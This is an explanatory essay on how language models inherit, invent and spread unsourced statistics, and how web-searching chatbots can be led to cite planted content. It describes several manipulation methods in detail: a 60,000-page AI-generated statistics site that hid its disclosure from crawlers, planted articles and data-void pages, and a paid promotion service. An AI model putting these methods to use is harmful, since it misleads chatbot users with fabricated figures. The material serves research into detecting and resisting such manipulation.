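| BERT, GPT-2 | No |
| GPT-3 | Consistently |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 | Yes |

In one test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The researchers compared what they knew about the models' training data and concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. In Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not*, Witzenberger explains that older models did not produce the phrase, which shows roughly when it entered the training data.

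This is good evidence that GPT-3 inherited the phrase, because a model is very unlikely to invent the same odd wording by chance. It is weaker evidence of how GPT-3 came to learn it. GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so GPT-2 might have been trained on the phrase without retaining it. The researchers don't report finding the page GPT-3 learned it from, and OpenAI has not published exactly what was in GPT-3's training data.

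Comparing models trained before and after a figure appeared is harder with old statistics. The 80% biodiversity figure was circulating by 2002, long before the first large language models, so no such model predates it. The comparison would work better for a figure that first appeared between the training of two otherwise similar models.

#### When the corpus is closed

The training data of most widely used chatbots is not public, so researchers often search a public web corpus instead. Ravichander and colleagues traced software packages invented by eight models, of which only OLMo had a published training corpus. They searched C4 for the Llama models and OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a figure is common in such a corpus, it was probably in the model's training data too. Its absence is very weak evidence that the model invented it, because the developer may have used other web pages,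 books or private data.

Researchers can also use membership inference attacks to try to infer from a model's behaviour whether its training data contained a particular passage, for example by measuring how much probability the model gives to it. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) distinguishes a passage that appeared directly from one that appeared only in altered form, such as a paraphrase. For a widely repeated statistic, even reliable evidence that one passage was absent would not show that the model made up the number, since it could have learned it from any of hundreds of others.

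### Asking the same question repeatedly

A user without access to the training data can still ask the model the same question several times. If the answers are 62%, 45% and 71%, they are probably fabricated. A model that has learned a figure from many pages should repeat it more consistently.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) provide some support for this idea in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They gave 16 models the same multiple-choice questions in different arrangements, and called an answer stable if two randomly chosen arrangements produced it at least 80% of the time. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, were stable. Many more answers changed on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Among the largest models from six families, answers changed at least once on 17–23% of TruthfulQA questions and 31–61% of Med-HALT questions.

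We would expect that pattern if models inherit popular myths but guess at obscure medical facts. However, Ganesh and colleagues did not search the training text. They also reordered the worked examples for TruthfulQA but the answer options for Med-HALT, and this difference may account for some of the gap.

Stable errors are not always inherited. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 random samples and in its single most likely response. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many stable ones. On the questions where a Qwen model made a stable error, a Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Different models should share these errors more often if they came mainly from myths on the web. Tan and colleagues do not know the cause, but suggest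 misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) identifies one way a fabrication can become stable. In reinforcement learning, a model often writes out its reasoning before answering, and developers may reward it only for the final answer. If the answer is correct, training reinforces the whole response, including any false statements in the reasoning.

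They extracted such statements from six models and later tested whether the models would choose them in multiple-choice questions. On average, the models chose the reinforced falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often than before, compared with an increase of 0.17 points for falsehoods they had generated on questions outside the training set. The effect on reinforced falsehoods was almost as strong when the model had withdrawn the statement later in its reasoning. So a model could invent a percentage during training and later repeat it, although no document had contained it. The increase is small, and a multiple-choice test doesn't show how often the models would state the falsehoods unprompted.

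Preferences can also become stable without false statements of this kind. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked models from four developers for 20,000 short stories. The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of them and a lighthouse in just over half. They searched the published training data of OLMo 3, one of the four models. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words that dominated the new stories, so a word's frequency in the training text could not explain how often the models used it. All four models had similar habits, so agreement between chatbots does not prove that they share a written source.

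Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a useful first check for guesswork, but if the answer is stable, a search of the training text is still needed. Varying numbers can also come from an inherited claim, as the bushfire arrest counts from Tian and Rizoiu's models did.

### Borrowed numbers and chance matches

A model can repeat a number from its training text in a claim that the text never made. *FactNet* (2026) sorted models' wrong answers to factual questions by the apparent mistake. In 34% the model seemed to have confused one person, place or thing with another, and in 28% it had substituted a different date, such as a date of death for a date of birth. Another 24% were distorted values, and 14% were values with no clear source. The first two groups probably include many real facts attached to the wrong question, though the labels only describe the errors and do not show where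 they came from.

Such a number still counts as fabricated, but HALoGEN could classify it as Type B if the original text contained the fact in another context. For example, suppose a model had read only a sentence about the 80% of forest that seven Philippine communities had preserved, and wrote that Indigenous territories hold 80% of the world's biodiversity. A search for "80%" would find the sentence about forest but not the claim about biodiversity.

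Conversely, a fabricated number can happen to match a published one. Coincidence is hardly a concern for long passages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested this with books published after the models were trained. The models were extremely unlikely to reproduce any text from these books, apart from stock phrases and popular quotations, which were probably in the training data anyway.

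Percentages are different because there are so few plausible ones. Suppose a model that has never read a figure picks evenly among the 19 multiples of five from 5% to 95%. It will match any one of them about 5% of the time. If a model that has learned the figure gives it 80% of the time, one match raises the odds that the figure was inherited rather than guessed about 15-fold. But if the figure is 80%, and a guessing model picks that number 15% of the time, the same match raises the odds only about fivefold. Interpreting a match properly therefore requires knowing which numbers the model would invent.

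Researchers can use publication dates to estimate how often a model gives the right percentage by chance. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) uses dates in a similar way for software, treating a package in a model's code as invented if nobody had registered it before the model's training data ended. For statistics, researchers could ask the model about surveys published after that date and count its correct answers. They would have to exclude surveys repeated every year, because the model could have read an earlier result.

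### A decisive experiment

A stronger test would change the training text and see whether the model's number changed with it. Researchers could take an open corpus, find every passage that states the 80% biodiversity claim, including paraphrases and translations, and train three otherwise identical models:

| Training text | Expected answer if the figure is inherited | Expected answer if the figure is fabricated |
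|---|---|---|
| Original passages | Mostly 80% | The model's usual spread of guesses |
| Passages removed | No special preference for 80% | The same spread |
| 80% changed to 60% in every passage | Mostly 60% | The same spread |

The altered version matters because deletion alone can mislead. Sindlinger and colleagues found that many facts survived it. If the answer moved from 80% to 60%, neither a general preference for round numbers nor a few missed passages could easily explain the change. The researchers would need to repeat the training with different random starting points, ask the question in many wordings, and measure the probability of each number instead of relying on a few replies. They would also need to include statistics of varying popularity and some invented topics for which no figure exists. Finally, they would have to test the models before and after post-training, in case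 that stage introduced or stabilised a number.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on unsourced statistics by early December 2026. Sindlinger and colleagues come closest in design, but they removed text about facts such as capitals and birthplaces without substituting a different answer. Tian and Rizoiu varied a number and its wording separately, but they added passages to an already pretrained model, and their figure came from a real police count.

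## How models with web search pick up and endorse invented figures

A chatbot that repeats an invented figure from a web search usually links to the page where it found the number, so the figure appears to have a source. In 2026 a search-marketing specialist published tens of thousands of pages of unchecked statistics to see whether chatbots would use them. Seven months later he reported that some of the numbers had appeared in an academic article and a bank's investment research.

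### The StateGlobe experiment

Metehan Yesilyurt works on generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing web content so that chatbots will cite it. In *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (4 March 2026), he describes registering a new domain, stateglobe.com, and combining 300 topics, such as how businesses divide their search-marketing budgets, with 200 countries. He used a script to send each of the 60,000 combinations to an OpenAI model with a request for 2026 projections based on industry trends. Each page had five key statistics, three paragraphs of analysis, and two questions with answers.

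His October account, *Publish stats, get cited* (2026), differs on several details:

| | March account | October account |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 60,000 | 50,000, plus 15,000 list articles added later |
| Model | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 |
| Cost | Under $10 for the model, about $20 in total | About $30, plus $20 for the list articles |

By either account, a page cost less than a tenth of a cent. Yesilyurt calls every number fake but also writes that he never checked any of them. "Unsourced" is more accurate, since the model may have reproduced some genuine figures.

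OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, found the site within minutes and made more than 29,000 requests in the first 12 hours. Google indexed almost all of the site within a week, but after two updates to its search engine the pages nearly vanished from its results. ChatGPT went on opening them. By October, Yesilyurt reported:

- about 72,000 page fetches in 30 days by ChatGPT-User, the agent that opens web pages while ChatGPT is answering someone
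- more than 10,000 visits from ChatGPT since March
- links from more than 330 other domains, including Shopify, DHL and Bluehost

*Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026), a French version of the story, lists four documents that reused the numbers: an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article, an Indian business publication, and a report by a Canadian community of influencers.

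These results warrant caution. In June 2026 Yesilyurt joined Peec AI, which sells services to companies that want to appear in chatbot answers, and the October account appeared on its blog. In *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that Yesilyurt examined only ChatGPT and used his own tools, and that outsiders cannot check the measurements. Yesilyurt also does not identify the academic article or the bank's note precisely enough for a reader to look them up, so his claim about where the numbers ended up is hard to trace.

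The count of 72,000 fetches may be too high, because any program can identify itself as ChatGPT-User. Duane Forrester found that 81.8% of the traffic labelled as AI assistants on his own new site was fake (*81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*, 2026). In March, Yesilyurt checked for this by comparing visitors' IP addresses with the ranges that OpenAI publishes. The October count comes from Cloudflare, which hosts the site, and it is unclear whether the same check was applied. If StateGlobe had the same share of fake traffic as Forrester's site, about 13,000 genuine fetches would remain, which is still a lot for a site that Google hardly shows.

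ChatGPT can also fetch a page without repeating its numbers, since it can open several pages for one answer and use none of them. Some of the questions may have come from companies like Peec AI rather than ordinary users. These companies regularly send chatbots the same questions to track which sites they cite, and Yesilyurt set up a dashboard for this kind of tracking for StateGlobe.

ChatGPT did not have a fair chance to recognise the experiment. Yesilyurt put a notice on the home page telling visitors that AI had generated the site, but he encoded it to hide it from crawlers so that GPTBot would not discount the content.

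### Citation laundering

Yesilyurt calls the spread of his numbers "citation laundering". As Cornelißen explains it, a figure with a year and a source beside it looks like evidence, so a model uses it in an answer. Someone copies the figure into a report, which others then cite. Yesilyurt says "every citation made it look more trustworthy", although the data was no truer.

This is amplification that starts with a chatbot choosing the source, a choice researchers made themselves with the 80% biodiversity figure. The chatbot finds the page, selects the number and supplies the link, and a user in a hurry may assume from the link that somebody has checked the number. Once the bank's note is online, a chatbot could also retrieve that instead of StateGlobe, and the figure would then appear to come from a financial institution. Yesilyurt's traffic counts can't show whether this has happened.

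According to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), a BBC journalist published a blog post of invented facts, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated them as true.

### Gullible models or missing competitors

The StateGlobe case does not show whether ChatGPT preferred StateGlobe's figures to better ones or found no others, which would be a different mistake. Probably nobody has done a survey for most of StateGlobe's 60,000 combinations of topic and country. Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject on which searches return little or no reliable content.

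Ahrefs, a search-marketing software company, tried to test this in 2025 with a fake brand. PPC Land describes the experiment and a critique of it by Roger Montti of *Search Engine Journal*. Ahrefs created a website for Xarumei, an imaginary maker of luxury paperweights, and asked eight AI products 56 questions about it. It then added an official FAQ to the website and planted three contradictory stories elsewhere, in a blog post, a Reddit discussion and a Medium article. The Medium article debunked some of the other inventions, then added its own, including nine employees and about 600 paperweights a year.

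Gemini at first doubted that the company existed, but after the stories appeared, it repeated the nine employees and 600 paperweights as facts. Perplexity and Grok repeated invented founders, cities and production figures. The two versions of ChatGPT did much better. They cited the official FAQ in 84% of their answers and accepted that the company would not disclose some information. Ahrefs concluded that models favor the most detailed story, even if it is false.

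Montti objected that Xarumei had no history, reputation or outside coverage, so a model had no reason to rank its website above a Reddit post. All the sources were equally new and fictional. He also counted 49 of the 56 questions as leading. One was about the defect rate of Xarumei's glass paperweights, which assumes that the company exists and somebody has measured the rate. The comparison was also lopsided because the FAQ mostly withheld details, while the planted stories supplied them.

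These are fair objections to the claim that chatbots choose lies over truth. But the lopsided comparison makes the test more relevant to unsourced statistics, because corrections to them often don't include a number either. ChatGPT and Gemini also responded differently although the same material was online for both, so a lack of competing information can't be the only reason some products repeated the stories.

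#### Planted posts on ten platforms

Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai varied how much other material existed on a topic in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). They published 27 articles about an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on a subject that people already discussed online. The articles appeared on nine public platforms, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese site Zhihu. Each contained markers, which were distinctive names, phrases or numbers that had not appeared in AI-search answers before. For seven days the researchers then questioned ten AI-search products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI search.

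Eight of the ten cited the articles on the invented concept. The table counts answers from the day on which each product first cited an article on that topic:

| Topic of the articles | Answers that cited an article | Answers that repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 19% | 4% |

The table leaves out products that never cited the articles and, for the other products, the days before they first cited them. Across all topics, the rates over the whole week were 17.5% and 7.5%.

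The pattern supports the idea that existing material protects against planted claims. The rows cover different sets of chatbots, which could distort the comparison, but the pattern also holds within Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, which repeated a marker in 66% of its answers about the invented concept and 3% of those about the invented product. The product was as new to the web as the concept, but a question about what to buy also brings up pages on real alternatives.

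Where the researchers published also made a large difference. In a separate test, their own WordPress site received no citations within a week, even with 40 posts. StateGlobe was also a stand-alone site, but it had more than a thousand times as many pages and seven months to attract links.

#### Filling a data void with one page

A single web page can be enough to get invented material into a model's answer. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, constructed 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Their introduction gives the example of a worried parent looking up a hoax supplement with a made-up name. The planted page appeared in 31% of the responses, nearly always with a citation. The rate was 42% for pages on sites that were easier for search engines to find.

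Sceptical wording from the user made little difference, though the study can rule out only large effects, such as halving the odds of success. Only 27% of the responses that cited or used the planted content carried any warning. Every question concerned a void, where no good source was available, so the results do not show what the models would have done if they had found one alongside the planted content.

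The same limitation applies to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little mainstream coverage. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the relevant answers. A data void can also be temporary. Full Fact, a British fact-checker, asks chatbots about claims just before publishing its own checks, and found multiple errors, including some about footage from the war with Iran.

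### When other sources disagree

In the planted-claim tests, researchers don't control what else the search returns, so they can't fully tell whether a model accepts claims too readily or just found no alternative. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) removed the search, gave each model four conflicting estimates at once and asked for a single answer.

The estimates appeared in an imitation of a workplace message thread. A senior colleague, an outside institution, an internal analyst and a third party discussed either the share of customers a company keeps, the return on advertising, or how common a disease is. Only the presentation of the analyst's message changed. Some versions gave a bare number, while others added a plausible method, with or without statistics. In others, the method was jargon that did not suit the task. The most important version paired a sound method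 with impossible statistics.

For customer retention, the analyst reported 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 customers. The usual formula for half the width of such an interval is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400) ≈ 0.017

A real interval would therefore run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, nearly 60 times as wide as the analyst's. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require a sample of about 8 million customers.

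The error in the advertising scenario is harder to see. The analyst divided 14 regions into two groups of seven and reported a p-value of 0.00003. There are 3,432 ways to divide the regions, so the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the disease scenario, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, but the highest published values are about 0.87.

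#### The Source Preference Index

To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley used a Source Preference Index (SPI):

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure, and c is the average of the other sources. An SPI of 0 means the estimate matched the average of the other sources, and an SPI of 1 means it matched the analyst's figure. In one example, the other sources averaged about 82%, the analyst claimed 49%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52–55%. An estimate of 52% gives an SPI of (52 − 82)/(49 − 82), or about 0.91.

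Pradhan and Goley ran more than a million trials on three Claude models, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. A bare number from the analyst had little effect when the other sources disagreed with it, and neither did unsuitable jargon. A sound method moved the estimates a long way, and statistics moved them further, even if they were impossible. The first two columns below give the SPI with the analyst alone against the others:

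| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

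The study's main result is that adding impossible statistics to a description of the method raised the SPI about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. For example, if the method alone gives an SPI of 0.40 and valid statistics raise it to 0.56, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.52. A careful reader would give impossible statistics no extra credit and might well trust the analyst less.

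The results behind the average also differ by scenario. Pradhan and Goley calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the answer. For customer retention, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the analyst 60% with a sound method and no statistics, 72% with valid statistics, and 60% with impossible ones. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 show almost the same pattern, so these three models withheld the extra influence where the error was easiest to spot. In the disease scenario, all three gave the analyst more influence with impossible statistics than with valid ones.

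#### Seeing the flaw without using it

The models could often find these errors when the researchers showed them the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. All six also criticised valid messages, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. By that measure, the models caught the flaw in the confidence interval at least 95% of the time. Most also caught the flaw in the correlation, though GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. No model caught the p-value error in the advertising scenario more than 23% of the time. Because the models mostly could not detect that error, only the other two scenarios support the finding that models ignore flaws they can detect.

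With all four sources present, the models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible interval in only 12–29% of cases. Even when they did, they often endorsed the analyst. Sonnet called one interval "suspicious" and then decided to "give significant weight" to the analysis.

Internal activity in two of the models suggests why. Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers on this activity in one scenario and tested them in another. With all four sources present, the classifiers could tell sound methods from unsuitable ones well above chance, but did no better than guessing at telling valid statistics from impossible ones. When the message stood alone, they could also tell valid statistics from impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley suggest that models learn from training text to associate the language of analysis with good sources, but get little practice at spotting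 bad numbers because published statistics are nearly always consistent with each other.

Warning the models to think critically about every source didn't help. Telling them to verify each source's statistics lowered the SPI for impossible statistics in all six models, but also lowered it for valid ones. The last two columns of the table show the effect of a checklist that named the exact errors to look for, but nobody would have such a checklist in practice. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces "blanket skepticism".

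Their own figures are a little more encouraging. The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, and GPT-5.4 lost very little trust in the valid ones. But with the checklist, three of the models trusted valid statistics less, and OLMo and Qwen trusted impossible ones more.

Most unsourced statistics would be harder to catch than these. "62% of companies test their backups" contains no contradiction, so a model that checked every calculation would still find nothing wrong. But bare numbers had little influence when three other sources disagreed. The models responded mainly to a description of how a number was obtained, and someone who invents a percentage for a web page can also invent a survey of 2,400 companies to support it. Newer models may also do better, and a tidy thread of four messages is very different from a web search.

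### Precision as a sign of confidence

People respond to exact numbers in a similar way. In *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), the psychologists Jerez-Fernández, Angulo and Oppenheimer studied precision as a cue to other people's confidence. The cue is often useful with people, because they tend to round when they guess, but a language model can produce an exact number as easily as a round one.

Other studies have found that people respond to signs of rigour that carry no information. Pradhan and Goley cite experiments in which meaningless equations made research look better to non-experts, and irrelevant neuroscience terms made bad explanations more convincing. Models that learn from human writing, and then from human ratings of their answers, could pick up the same preferences.

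According to Pradhan and Goley, people stop trusting precision that they recognise as impossible, whereas models do not. The finding about models comes from their experiment, but the claim about people comes from earlier research that used different tasks. Few people reading a busy message thread would work out the smallest possible p-value for 14 regions. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same threads.

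If people, like models, favor text with exact figures, a person who checks a chatbot's answer may miss the same invented figure the model missed. The precision that led the model to rate a page as useful can also make the answer look reliable to the reader.

### What publishers gain by adding numbers

Website owners have a commercial reason to supply such figures, because a citation in a chatbot's answer can bring visitors and publicity. Similarweb's *Original Data as a GEO Moat* advises companies to lead with the number and to attach a source, a sample and a date. It also recommends publishing the same finding in several places, such as a report, a blog post and a social media summary.

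This is reasonable advice for a company that has done the research, since a date and a sample help readers judge a figure. But a model has access only to the format, which is easy to imitate. StateGlobe copied the look of a statistics portal for about $50, and only Statista, an established portal, was more visible in the prompts Yesilyurt tracked. Publishing one finding in three places also makes circular reporting more likely.

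Liu and colleagues paid a generative engine optimization (GEO) vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms, and within an hour one AI-search product had cited a post and repeated its markers. This was a single purchase, so it does not show how often such services succeed.

The evidence that statistics in particular attract citations is less settled than marketing advice implies. The paper usually cited is *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, which introduced the term "generative engine optimization". They took sets of pages that a search system had already retrieved, rewrote one page in each set, and measured how much of the answer drew on it, giving more weight to text near the beginning of the answer. The three best methods were adding statistics, adding quotations and citing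 sources, which improved this measure by roughly 30–40%.

That result applies only to pages the system has already found, and finding them may be the harder part. None of the 40 posts on Liu and colleagues' own WordPress site received a citation, even though they followed the same template as the team's other articles, including features such as statistics and quotations.

Later tests disagree about the effect. Guerra and colleagues examined 15 page features from earlier research and found that five helped pages get retrieved and cited: statistics near the top of the page, correct technical terms, an early summary, citations in the text, and safety guidance. Their main experiment added all five together, so it did not measure the effect of statistics alone. *C-SEO Bench*, a 2025 study by Haritz Puerto and colleagues, found that rewriting methods of this kind were largely ineffective and sometimes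 made a page less prominent. Moving a page higher in the model's input worked much better, and the gains from rewriting shrank as more competitors rewrote their pages too.

Even if adding statistics does little, publishers have a reason to try it as long as they believe it works and can invent a figure with almost no effort. Chatbots that answer from official databases would reduce that incentive, but only for quantities that an official body measures.

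## What happens when model-written figures return to training data

A figure that a chatbot invents can end up on a public web page, as the StateGlobe numbers may have done, and developers may later collect that page for pretraining. Whether models get worse in general when they learn from earlier models' output is a separate question from whether this recycling spreads a particular unsourced number. People often treat the two as one. A model can lose much of its rarer knowledge but keep the most repeated figures, and it can repeat a baseless figure without any overall decline.

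### Whether recycling degrades models

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the general question famous with a 2023 preprint and a 2024 article in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. They called the resulting decline "model collapse." Early on, a model loses the rare parts of the original text, and later its output bears little resemblance to that text.

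In this design, each generation's output replaces the text before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared it with one in which text accumulates, as it does on the web. They pretrained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories grew over the generations. When the researchers kept the old stories and added the new ones, the error stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even this experiment began with synthetic text.)

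Accumulation also gives later models more text to learn from. To check whether the extra text explained the result, the researchers replaced the old stories with a synthetic collection as large as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, there is an exact formula for each case. The original data consist of T examples with d input values each, and every outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights. It then generates new outcomes for the same inputs, with new noise, and the next model learns from those. After n generations, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is

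replace: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulate: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays bounded however many generations follow. With accumulation, the outcomes from generation i make up only 1/i of the data, so their noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error as it would with replacement, where every generation adds its noise in full.

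Suppose there are 111 examples with 10 inputs each and the noise variance is 1. The fraction at the front is then 10/100, or 0.1, and the errors are:

| Generation | Replace | Replace, but with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

In the middle column, the error grows slowly but without limit, so more data alone does not solve the problem. The models also need the original data.

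Accumulation worked less well in an experiment with image generators, where the error still rose over the generations, though much more slowly than with replacement. The formulas measure how far a model drifts from the original data, which may itself be wrong. If the original text contains an unsourced statistic, a model that stays close to that text will keep repeating it.

#### Eight meanings of collapse

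Researchers disagree about how likely model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. For *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. One counts any increase in error as collapse, while another requires the error to grow without limit. Others concern the loss of rare content or the appearance of output that the original data do not support.

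Researchers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same result. In one study, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. In Shumailov's experiment with OPT-125m, the error rose, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above its starting level. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this counts as collapse only because later generations began writing text that the original model would never have produced.

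Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline in practice, because developers keep old data and add to it, but they think models will lose some rare content. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the two papers are not independent. An invented statistic that spread from model to model would fit the definition of model collapse that concerns unsupported output, but it would barely change an average error over millions of sentences.

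### What happens to facts over several generations

One newer experiment measured factual accuracy directly. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025), Keisha, Wu and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on text that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic. They tested each generation of the model on 500 questions about history, geography, religion and world facts. Accuracy fell in all three cases, and sooner when more of the text was synthetic. For a while, the models' answers stayed well-formed but became increasingly wrong.

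One question was about what two groups in ancient India had jointly opposed. With 50% synthetic text, the fourth-generation model gave the right answer a probability of 88%. The sixth gave a wrong answer 90%, and the eleventh gave it 98%. However, the model had also got this question wrong before the recycling began. All three mixtures contained synthetic text, so comparing them can't show how much of the decline came from repeated fine-tuning itself.

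Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, included that comparison. Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each to one of 50 cities, and generated sentences such as "X lives in Y". Some people appeared hundreds of times in the training text and others about once. Each generation of OPT-125m learned from a mixture of fresh, correct sentences and text from the previous generation. Le then asked the models where each person lived. These are the average accuracies for generations 6 to 10:

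| Fresh text in the mixture | Each generation starts from the original pretrained model | Each generation continues from the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 81% |

Models trained only on fresh text got 55% right. The middle column is probably closer to industry practice, because as of early 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no frontier model whose developers had continued training from the previous model's parameters.

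The loss was very uneven. Accuracy barely declined over ten generations for the people who appeared most often, because a fact stated in many documents is less likely to be lost in sampling. Suppose one document in a corpus of N states a fact, and the next corpus is N documents drawn at random from the first, with repeats allowed. The chance that the fact disappears is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37%. If ten documents state it, the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

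The same calculation applies to false claims, so training on model-written text is much more likely to eliminate an obscure survey result than a popular statistic with no source.

Le also moved some of the people to new cities between generations. When 40% moved each time and 30% of the text was fresh, models that started from the original parameters gave an outdated city for 8% of people, compared with 21% for models that continued from the previous generation. Models can therefore keep repeating a claim after the correct answer has changed.

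### How the share of one figure changes

Whether a particular figure spreads depends on how often models repeat it compared with how often they read it. This formula illustrates the point:

p′ = (1 − s)q + s·f(p)

Here p is the share of texts on a question that contain the figure in the current training corpus, and p′ is that share in the next corpus. q is the share in new human-written text, and s is the fraction of the next corpus that is synthetic. f(p) is how often a model trained on the current corpus gives the figure when it writes about the question.

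Suppose 60% of texts carry the figure at the start, fresh human text also carries it 60% of the time, and half of the next corpus is synthetic. The numbers are invented, and the results depend on f:

| How the model answers | f(0.6) | Share after one generation | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never gives the figure | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| In proportion to its training text | 0.60 | 60% | 60% |
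| It moderately favours the more common answer | 0.69 | 65% | 75% |
| It always gives the majority answer | 1 | 80% | 80% |

If f(p) = p, recycling does not spread the figure. If p starts away from q, it moves towards q, and the gap shrinks by a factor of s each generation. The third row squares the odds between two possible answers. Software does this when the answer depends on a single token and the temperature is 0.5. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens.

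A model that always gives the majority answer can also keep a figure in circulation after people have stopped believing it. Suppose the figure's share has reached 80% when a correction cuts q from 60% to 10%. If half of the corpus is synthetic, the share falls only to 55%, which is still a majority, so the model keeps giving the figure and the share stays at 55%. If only 30% is synthetic, the share falls to 37% in the first generation and 7% in the second.

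The formula leaves out older text. If developers keep earlier corpora, the share will change more slowly in either direction.

#### Evidence on how often models repeat a common answer

Nobody appears to have measured f for an unsourced statistic, but several experiments suggest what it might look like. One is the study of contradictory mathematics solutions, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. When half of the solutions followed one consistent false rule, models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters gave the correct and false answers almost equal probability, which is close to f(p) = p. Models rated the false answer as more likely in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

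The comparisons show which answer a model favours, so they approximate f for a model that always gives its most likely answer. If f rises in a straight line between those two results, the figure in the example above would settle at about 71%. This estimate is rough at best, because the models were small and trained on artificial problems.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studied the same question for biases, such as gender bias in a model's predictions. It found that feedback amplified a bias less when the model's outputs resembled random samples from its training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues likewise found that error grew faster under replacement when they generated the stories at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1.

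Post-training often pushes models towards common answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers in 96 categories from 105 models, and found that most of the shift towards other models' answers came from supervised fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that two versions of a model went through the same three stages of training but lost variety at different stages. It advises developers who want varied output not to train on text from only one or two other models.

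Narrowing is not inevitable. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models' answers vary more than the target data, and further fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. Post-training can also teach a model to reject a well-known myth, which makes f smaller than p.

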